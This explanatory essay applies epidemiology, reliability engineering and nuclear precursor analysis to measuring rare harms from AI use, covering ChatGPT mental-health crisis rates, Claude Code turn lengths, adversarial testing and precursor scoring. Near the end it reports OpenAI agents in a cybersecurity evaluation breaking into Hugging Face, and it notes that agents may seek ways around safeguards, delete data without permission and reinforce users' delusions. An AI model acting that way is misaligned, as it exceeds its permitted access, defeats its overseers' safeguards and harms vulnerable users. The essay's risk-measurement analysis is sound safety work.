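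|---|---|---|
| Alcohol intake | 300 ml a week | 0.97 |
| Body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by height in metres squared) | 30, the usual definition of obesity | 0.94 |
| Blood pressure | 140 mm Hg | 0.85 |
| Sodium intake | 250 mmol a day | 0.78 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between populations that a straight line accounts for. By this measure, mean alcohol intake accounts for about 94% of the variation in heavy drinking, and mean sodium intake for about 61% of the variation in high sodium intake.

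The correlation between average drinking and the share of heavy drinkers is partly circular, because heavy drinkers raise the average. Rose and Day tried to allow for this by also comparing the share of high values with the mean of everyone else. AI usage data would have the same problem, so the median is better than the mean for testing whether typical use predicts extreme cases.

A normal curve shows why the mean can matter so much. If μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and T the threshold, the share of people above the threshold is

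1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. The table compares two changes. In one, the mean rises by half a standard deviation, which for the height of adult men would be about 3.5 cm. In the other, the mean stays put and the standard deviation grows by 20%.

| Threshold, in original standard deviations above the original mean | Share above it at first | After the mean rises | After the spread widens |
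|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% (1.9 times) | 20% (1.3 times) |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% (2.9 times) | 4.8% (2.1 times) |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% (4.6 times) | 0.62% (4.6 times) |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% (7 times) | 0.043% (14 times) |

A modest rise in a population's average increases the number of extreme cases by a larger factor than the number of milder ones. A wider spread can do the same even if the average doesn't change, so someone who counts only the cases more than three standard deviations above the original average can't tell which change occurred.

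These multiples assume a normal distribution. In a Pareto distribution with α = 2, making every turn 20% longer would raise the share of turns above any high threshold by 44%.

Rose believed that populations keep roughly the same spread as their average moves. Razak and Corsi (2013), in *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, questioned this assumption using surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries. Their paper is one of a series of studies showing that as a country's average body mass index rises, the spread widens and the heaviest people gain the most.

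The lower tail follows the mean less closely than the upper tail does. Razak, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys*, repeated Rose and Day's analysis on 524,380 women in 65 countries. The correlation between mean body mass index and obesity was 0.97. For severe underweight (an index below 16), it was −0.61, so the mean accounted for only 38% of the variation in severe underweight between countries. A country's average weight can therefore rise while severe underweight stays about as common.

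Razak and colleagues acknowledge that common conditions affect the mean more than rare ones do, which may explain part of the difference. When they removed the extreme cases before calculating the mean, all the correlations weakened, but obesity still followed the mean more closely than underweight did.

These findings qualify Rose's argument without overturning it. A much larger analysis of changes between 1985 and 2016, *Heterogeneous contributions of change in population distribution of body mass index* (Iurilli, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), found that shifts of the whole distribution explained most of the change in obesity and underweight, but less of the change in severe obesity, which lies further out in the tail.

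The average predicts the tail when a change affects nearly everyone and leaves the shape of the distribution the same. The average can't be relied on this way when the change affects only some people, or when the population contains different groups whose proportions are shifting. An analyst can check which case applies by tracking several percentiles over time. Rose and Day compared different populations, and a strong correlation between countries does not guarantee that one country's tail will follow its mean from year to year.

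Claude Code's turn durations fail this check. The median stayed flat at about 45 seconds, but it would have risen to about 81 if every turn had lengthened in the same proportion as the 99.9th percentile. So whatever lengthened the longest turns did not affect all turns alike, and nobody could have predicted the rise in the 99.9th percentile from the median.

### Severe cases come to light first

Tails can also mislead because extreme cases are easier to find. In a new epidemic, doctors usually see the sickest patients first, while people with mild symptoms stay home and are not counted. This makes the disease look more dangerous than it is, an error epidemiologists call severity bias.

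By 5 May 2009, early in the influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization had received reports of 822 laboratory-confirmed cases in Mexico, including 29 deaths, a case fatality ratio (deaths divided by cases) of 3.5%. The United States had reported 403 confirmed cases and one death, or 0.25%. The virus was the same, but Mexico had found many of its cases among hospital patients, while American investigators were also testing schoolchildren and travellers with mild illness.

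Later that month, Christophe Fraser and colleagues used the number of travellers who had caught the virus in Mexico to estimate total infections there, including those Mexico had missed. They estimated that about 23,000 people in Mexico had been infected by late April. With that denominator, the fatality ratio was about 0.4%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 1.8%.

By the end of the year, Anne Presanis and colleagues had better data on mild illness during the American spring wave. Using surveys of how often sick people seek medical care, they estimated that 0.048% of people with symptoms had died. Their estimate was 0.007% when they instead used New Yorkers' own reports of flu-like illness. That figure may be too low, because some of those New Yorkers probably had other infections.

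The last estimate is one five-hundredth of the ratio from Mexico's first confirmed cases. Some of the gap could reflect real differences between the countries, such as how soon patients got treatment, but most of it came from counting more of the mild cases.

Early fatality figures can also be too low, because people die some time after they fall ill. If total cases double every week and deaths come two weeks after diagnosis, dividing total deaths so far by total cases so far gives only a quarter of the true ratio.

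Changes in testing can make a trend appear where there is none. Suppose 10,000 people catch a virus every week and 10 of them die, all in hospitals that test for it. If tests find 200 infections a week in March and 800 a week in April, reported cases quadruple and the apparent fatality ratio falls from 5% to 1.25%. Newspapers could report that the virus was spreading faster and becoming milder, although neither was true. Similarly, if an AI company began checking four times as many conversations for misuse, misuse could seem to be becoming more common and less severe when neither had changed.

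Sentinel surveillance avoids much of this by fixing who gets tested. Health authorities choose a set of clinics, which apply the same definition of illness every week and test patients by a fixed rule. For influenza, the World Health Organization defines the illness as a fever of at least 38 °C and a cough that began within the last ten days. The clinics report the share of their tests that are positive, which a surge of testing elsewhere does not affect.

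The method has limits. The clinics may serve unusual patients, though a steady bias distorts the trend less than the level. They also see only people who decide to visit a doctor, and alarming news can change that decision. Because the clinics test few people, they can easily miss something very rare.

### Signs of psychosis and suicidal planning on ChatGPT

The public first learned of mental health crises among ChatGPT users through lawsuits and news stories about individual deaths. Such cases can show that severe harm occurred, but not how common it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for all users.

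Raicu recalls in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used that figure to convert the rates into numbers of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users and the same rate |
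|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in both rows, so adding the rows would overstate the total. Futurism reported that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts, twice what the rate implies. Its figure probably also includes users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a separate category that OpenAI also put at 0.15%.

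The last column applies the October rates to the newest user count, so it shows the effect of user growth alone if those rates still held. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but no new rates. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion by September.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base becoming more global and diverse, so a new rate could differ from an earlier one because different people are using ChatGPT. OpenAI also warned in October that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable.

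#### A rate, a count and a cause

The 0.07% rate describes how common these signs are among users, but the count of 560,000 matters more for deciding how many crisis counsellors or safeguards people need. If the number of users grows fast enough, the count can rise even while the rate falls.

Neither number measures how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total is 560,000 if the same users show signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they are different people each week. Epidemiologists distinguish prevalence, the share of people who have a condition during some period, from incidence, the rate at which new cases appear. OpenAI published only a weekly prevalence.

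The published figure also measures the prevalence of conversations flagged by a detection system, not of diagnoses. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.03% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.07% of users, and over 40% of those flags would be wrong. If an update raised the false-alarm rate from 0.03% to 0.1%, the published figure would double even if nobody's mental health had changed.

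OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The medical reference service epocrates describes a classifier that looked for mental health conversations in WildChat. It caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Two thirds of its flags were right, because such conversations were fairly common in the test sample. With the same error rates and a condition that affects 0.07% of people, about 99 flags in 100 would be wrong. OpenAI's system must have a much lower false alarm rate, because a 5% rate would have flagged several per cent of users.

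OpenAI measured signs of crisis, not what led to them, so a claim about cause needs different evidence. Futurism nevertheless presented the rates as an insight into crises that unfold after a chatbot has validated someone's delusions. Some people were surely ill before they used ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were ill. For others, the conversations may have made things worse.

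Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing the sick with the healthy would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking could not explain why one person had it and another did not. Similarly, if every user talks to a model that agrees too readily, comparing users in crisis with other users will show who is vulnerable but may not show how much the model contributed. OpenAI could learn more by releasing a less agreeable model to randomly chosen users first and comparing their later conversations with everyone else's.

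#### From crises to harm

The harm also depends on how the model responds. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of inadequate responses in conversations about severe mental health symptoms by 65% compared with the August version. If that improvement lasted and signs of crisis stayed equally common per user, there would be about 56% fewer inadequate responses even with 25% more users.

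On OpenAI's test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated model behaved as desired 92% of the time, up from 27%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go badly, so it would be wrong to apply the 8% failure rate to 560,000 people and conclude that there are 45,000 failures a week. Using that rate for all users would repeat the mistake of estimating a virus's fatality rate from hospital patients.

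Transluce, an independent research organisation, ran over 50,000 simulated conversations between AI models and users in crisis. In results from August 2026, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. This is good evidence that the models' behaviour has improved, because Transluce could give different models the same simulated users. The simulations do not measure how many real users are in crisis, and many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases.

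Most of the harm might occur outside the flagged group, even if every user in that group were counted correctly. Suppose users with signs of psychosis or mania have a one-in-1,000 chance each week of being seriously harmed by a response, and everyone else has a one-in-a-million chance. With 800 million users, 560 of the 560,000 flagged users would be harmed each week, along with about 800 of the others. Flagged users would have to be more than 1,400 times as vulnerable as the others to account for half the harm. These risks are invented, and the true ratio might be higher or lower. Whether OpenAI should concentrate on detecting crises or on how the model treats everybody depends on that ratio.

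#### A sentinel sample of conversations

OpenAI could track the rate much as sentinel clinics track influenza. Each week it would draw a random sample of users by the same rule and weight it to a fixed mix of countries, ages and account types. Drawing a new sample each time avoids the problem that cohorts have when users leave. When OpenAI introduced a new detection system, it would run the old one alongside it for several weeks to measure how much of any change in the rate came from the switch. Clinicians would also read some conversations that the system had not flagged, which is the only way to learn what it misses.

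Outsiders can't do this without the companies' records, and Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames their secrecy for much of the current ignorance. Transluce has made a start by releasing an anonymised dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

The sample would have to be large. Among 100,000 users, a rate of 0.07% means about 70 flagged users a week, and chance alone would usually vary that number from about 54 to 86. A doubling would stand out within a week, but detecting a 10% rise would take months of data or a sample of several million users.

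## What does reliability engineering teach about the most heavily used units?

A random sample of units is slow to reveal faults that appear only after heavy use, because most units in it will have seen little use. Engineers who maintain aircraft and spacecraft therefore closely watch fleet leaders, the units with the most hours or flights. If a part tends to crack after 36,000 flights, the crack will appear on the leaders first, and airlines can inspect the other aircraft before they reach that point.

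In September 2019, mechanics converting several Boeing 737-800s into freighters found cracks in fittings that help hold the wings to the fuselage. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, reported that these aircraft had made between 35,578 and 37,329 flights. According to AirInsight (2019), the parts had reached only about a third of their expected life. The FAA gave airlines a week to inspect aircraft with more than 30,000 flights and a year to inspect those with more than 22,600.

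That first order covered the area around two fasteners, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019), which replaced it. By the following year, inspections covered eight fasteners. The most heavily used planes had revealed a weak part, but not every place that needed checking for cracks.

Inspecting the most heavily used aircraft works because the others share their design. A fault can also carry over to a later model. According to a CBS News report relayed by AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' society, the FAA ordered checks on hundreds of 737 Max jets after inspectors found cracks in older 737s.

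Engineers also need to know what makes a part age. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost about five metres of its upper cabin in flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each. An aircraft on eight-hour routes would log the same hours in about 4,400 flights. Cabin pressure strains the fuselage on every flight, so a ranking by hours would have badly understated this aircraft's age.

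MASAAG, a British advisory group on military aircraft, notes that some corrosion depends on elapsed time rather than on hours flown or number of flights. The USAF adjusts for how severely each aircraft was flown by converting its flying time into "equivalent flight hours."

Finally, the other units have to age in the same way as the most heavily used ones. Lectromec's *Applying Technology to your Fleet* warns that aircraft with different uses age differently, so test results from one may not apply to another.

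NASA used ground tests to look for faults before they developed in its most-flown spacecraft. *Space Shuttle Fleet Leader Program at WSTF* describes how, from 1989, engineers ran Shuttle thrusters and fuel systems through simulated flights and maintenance periods. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1992) similarly called for test engines to run far longer than the most-used engine in the flying fleet.

### Are heavy AI users fleet leaders?

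Heavy AI users meet the first condition well. Everyone using the same version of a model gets the same weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so the copies are more alike than any two aircraft. The software around the model varies more, since one user may let an agent delete files while another only lets it read them.

Ageing is the weakest part of the comparison. A model's weights don't wear out, so a mistake that a heavy user discovers after 5,000 hours was usually possible in the first hour. According to GlobalSpec's *Applied Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, overhauls of early jet engines showed that many of their components hardly deteriorated with use either.

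Some risks around an agent may still build up with use. During a long run, the agent has more earlier work to keep track of. Over months, a user may grant it more permissions and accumulate code that no human has read. The number of permissions or the amount of unread code might measure ageing better than hours of use do.

It is also doubtful that ordinary users will follow the heaviest ones. The research on lead users gave only limited support for expecting this, and models may change before it can happen. An OpenAI employee who ran Codex at the 99th-percentile rate for a week would log as many hours as the median employee does in 28 weeks. If OpenAI replaced the model after four months, the median employee would never use it for that many hours.

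The length of a single run needs separate treatment, because an ordinary user can start a 40-hour job tomorrow. For aircraft structures, the FAA uses a "limit of validity", the maximum amount of use for which engineering data support the maintenance programme. A developer could similarly state the longest run its safety tests cover. If the tests stopped at eight hours, even a perfect result would offer little assurance about the fortieth hour.

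### How soon the first failure comes

Engineers often describe lifetimes with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a unit survives beyond time t is

e^(−(t/η)^β)

The scale η is the time by which 63% of units have failed. The shape β describes how the hourly risk of failure changes with age. That risk is constant if β is 1 and rises as the unit wears if β is above 1.

With n identical units in equal use, no failure has happened by time t only if all n have survived. Multiplying their survival chances gives e^(−n(t/η)^β), which is another Weibull distribution with a smaller scale. The mean time to the first failure is

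η · n^(−1/β) · Γ(1 + 1/β)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. With β = 2 and n = 1,000, Γ(1.5) is 0.886 and n^(−1/2) is 0.0316, so the answer is about 0.028η. If η is 10,000 hours, a single unit lasts 8,860 hours on average, but the first failure among 1,000 comes after about 280.

| Shape β | Mean life of one unit | First failure among 1,000 | First failure among 1 million |
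|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | η | 0.001η | 0.000001η |
| 2 (gradual wear) | 0.89η | 0.028η | 0.00089η |
| 4 (rapid wear late in life) | 0.91η | 0.16η | 0.029η |

An early first accident is therefore poor evidence that a new product is less safe than an old one. Even if no user became less safe, fivefold growth in users, roughly what Codex saw in the first half of 2026, would make the first failure come 5 times sooner if the risk per hour is constant, or 2.2 times sooner if the risk rises in proportion to time in use (β = 2).

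The same distribution shows how much fleet leaders depend on wear. Imagine 1,000 units that start work together, one of which runs 28 times as many hours a day as each of the others. That is the ratio between the 99th percentile and the median at OpenAI. The chance that this unit fails first is

28^β / (28^β + 999)

The chance that the most heavily used unit fails first is 2.7% if β is 1 (constant risk), 44% if β is 2 and 99.8% if β is 4 (rapid wear). Engineers can therefore almost always get the first warning by watching that one unit if wear is rapid, but an ordinary unit fails first 97% of the time if risk is constant.

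AI failures that can happen at any moment resemble the constant-risk case. A company that reviewed only its heaviest users' records would usually miss the first such failure, so it would do better to sample from all hours of use. The heaviest users would deserve extra attention if their risk per hour were higher, for instance because they gave agents more dangerous permissions.

### Speeding up failure on purpose

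Engineers can make conditions harsher instead of waiting for heavy use. In an accelerated life test, they raise the temperature, voltage or pressure until failures that would take years happen in weeks. They then use a formula to work out how long the product would last in normal use.

For failures caused by chemical reactions, the usual formula is the Arrhenius relationship, in which reactions speed up with temperature. The acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one test hour represents, is

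e^((E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test))

E is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reaction must overcome. T is temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. For an electronic component that normally runs at 55 °C, with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, testing at 125 °C gives a factor of about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven represent nearly nine years of use.

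A small error in E changes the factor greatly. The factor is 42 if E is actually 0.6 and 145 if it is 0.8. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) notes that engineers justify such extrapolations "correctly or incorrectly" by physical models or long experience with similar units.

The formula also doesn't work if the stress causes a new kind of failure. At 250 °C, the component's plastic case might melt before the slow reaction did any harm. The engineer could not use those failures to estimate how long the component lasts at 55 °C.

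Murthy and Phoenix (2009), in *Designing of a Fleet-Leader Program for Carbon Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels*, worked out how severely to test fibre-wrapped gas tanks for spacecraft, which can burst without warning after a long time under pressure. If a manufacturing error has weakened the fleet, a test tank should have more than a 95% chance of failing well before the end of the design life. If the fleet is sound, that chance should be below 1%, because a false alarm would start a costly and inconclusive investigation.

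In one example, vessels are designed for a one-in-a-million chance of failure, but their true chance is one in 200. If the risk is constant over time, testing a single vessel meets the targets for both detecting the flaw and passing sound vessels when the acceleration factor is between about 600 and 10,000. Below that range, the test would probably miss the flaw, and above it, a sound vessel would fail too often.

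Murthy and Phoenix also advise deciding in advance how to respond to a failure, since a decision made afterwards is less likely to be objective. In an earlier programme they describe, NASA used small test vessels as fleet leaders, putting them under slightly higher stress than it thought the Shuttle's tanks would bear. Later analysis found that the Shuttle's largest tanks were under more stress than the test vessels.

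Adversarial testing of AI models is a kind of accelerated test that uses hostile prompts instead of heat. If hostile prompts produce a failure 1,000 times as often as ordinary ones, testing 10,000 of them could replace testing ten million ordinary prompts. But testers seldom know this ratio, and the failure that hostile prompts produce may differ from the one that occurs in ordinary use. For example, testers who get a model to reveal a password through an elaborate trick still don't know how often it would leak one by mistake.

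Angell and colleagues avoided the first problem by using importance sampling, which let them calculate the factor for each harmful answer. A tester who writes hostile prompts by hand can't calculate this factor.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Another way to learn about rare disasters is to count minor accidents, which are much more common. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed the best-known ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury.

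Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion. Critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, objected that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio of minor to major accidents because his original records are unavailable. The ratio also depends on how many harmless accidents people report.

The larger problem is that different accidents have different causes. Suppose a factory has 1,000 paper cuts a year, none of them dangerous, and ten electrical faults, each with a one-in-ten chance of killing someone. Eliminating the paper cuts would reduce accidents by 99% but prevent no deaths. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that a low rate of personal injuries had given a false picture of how safely the refinery controlled its dangerous processes.

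Minor and severe accidents can move in opposite directions. Carrier Management (2026) reported figures from Lytx, which sells monitoring systems for vehicle fleets. In 2025, minor collisions rose by 5% and low-severity incidents by 16%, while severe crashes per mile fell by 4% and moderately severe collisions by 41%. Better detection of minor accidents might explain part of the rise, but these figures do not fit a constant ratio of minor to severe accidents.

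Small events are better evidence about large ones when both happen in the same way and differ only in severity. An agent that deletes a scratch file without permission has done the same thing as one that deletes a customer database, so the first event is a useful warning of the second. Even a large number of spelling mistakes in the agent's messages would not be a useful warning of a deleted database.

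### Measuring how close an event came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close each event at a reactor came to damaging the core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an expert committee recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse precursors, events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant without damaging the core.

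Analysts start with a computer model of the combinations of failures that would damage the plant's core. They mark whatever failed during the event as failed and leave everything else with its usual chance of failing. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have damaged the core.

In a much simplified nuclear plant, the core is damaged if outside power fails and neither of two backup generators works. Each generator has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the other. If a storm cuts the power, the chance of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If a second storm cuts the power while one generator is out for repair, the chance is 1 in 50. Both storms may end harmlessly, and each counts as one event, but core damage was 50 times as likely in the second.

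Some faults come to light before an emergency exposes them, such as a generator that would not have started. Analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A fault that lasts 200 days therefore scores about twice as high as the same fault lasting 100 days.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant one at one in 1,000. In 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at Browns Ferry that scored 0.4.

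Precursor risk also has a heavy upper tail. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, with no trend in their rate. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so their average risk was about 67 times that of the other 72. A count of precursors mostly reflects those 72, so the NRC also tracks the sum of the probabilities.

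Counting only the worst events would leave almost nothing to analyse. The NRC (2026) reported that in fiscal 2025 no event at a commercial nuclear plant met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, the category it reports to Congress. A year without one is compatible with a wide range of risk levels.

The NRC's estimates for the significant precursors from 1973 to 1979 add up to about 0.96, so one would expect about one accident with core damage. There was one, Three Mile Island, which the sum excludes. This rough agreement is encouraging but weak evidence for the estimates, because a single accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, and because Browns Ferry and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco account for nearly three quarters of the sum.

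The scores depend on how complete the plant models are. Most models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, although a fire produced the highest score on the NRC's list. Analysts have to assess those hazards separately, often without an exact number.

Road engineers have many more actual accidents to compare with near misses. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, studied vehicles crossing each other's paths at signalised intersections. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the crossing point and the next reaching it. A gap of zero means a collision, so they used extreme value theory to extrapolate from short gaps to zero and estimate the number of crashes.

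At seven of twelve sites, the estimate fell within the range implied by past crash records. This is promising, but a reliable method should have succeeded at nearly all of them. Songchitruksa and Tarko attributed the wide uncertainty to short observation periods. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would be about as precise as four years of crash counts.

The method works as well as it does because a gap directly measures how close an accident came to happening, unlike the length of an agent's turn.

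### A break-in during testing

In July 2026, according to METR's investigation, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing, which public usage percentiles do not cover, so a reader following only the median and the 99.9th percentile of customers' turns would have seen no sign of it.

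A precursor analysis would begin with the safeguards between the agents and more serious harm. Analysts would mark the ones that failed and estimate the chance that the others would have failed too. If three safeguards remained, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, the conditional probability of serious harm would be one in 1,000. If one mistake could disable all three, that probability might be as high as one in ten.

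The NRC has decades of records of how often pumps and generators fail. AI companies have much less experience with their safeguards, and agents, unlike pumps, may look for ways around them. An estimate for the July break-in would therefore be rough, but it could still help rank the event against others, and making it would require analysts to state which safeguards they were relying on.

The break-in is more relevant to ordinary use if the same failure could happen there. Hacking evaluations use tasks that few customers request, much as an oven test exposes a component to temperatures it will never meet in service. If the agents went too far only because the task involved hacking, the event is mainly a warning about how companies run such evaluations. But if they would do the same whenever an obstacle blocked their goal, it is a warning about every long, lightly supervised run. OpenAI could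 investigate this by giving the same agents ordinary tasks with similar obstacles, in an environment with no route to outside systems.

The weaknesses that made the break-in possible may also have existed before July. Under the NRC's method for hidden faults, every earlier evaluation that ran under the same conditions would then count toward the risk, even if nothing went wrong. To calculate a break-in rate, outsiders would need to know how many such evaluations ran and for how long. One break-in in a hundred evaluations would call for a very different response from one in a million.
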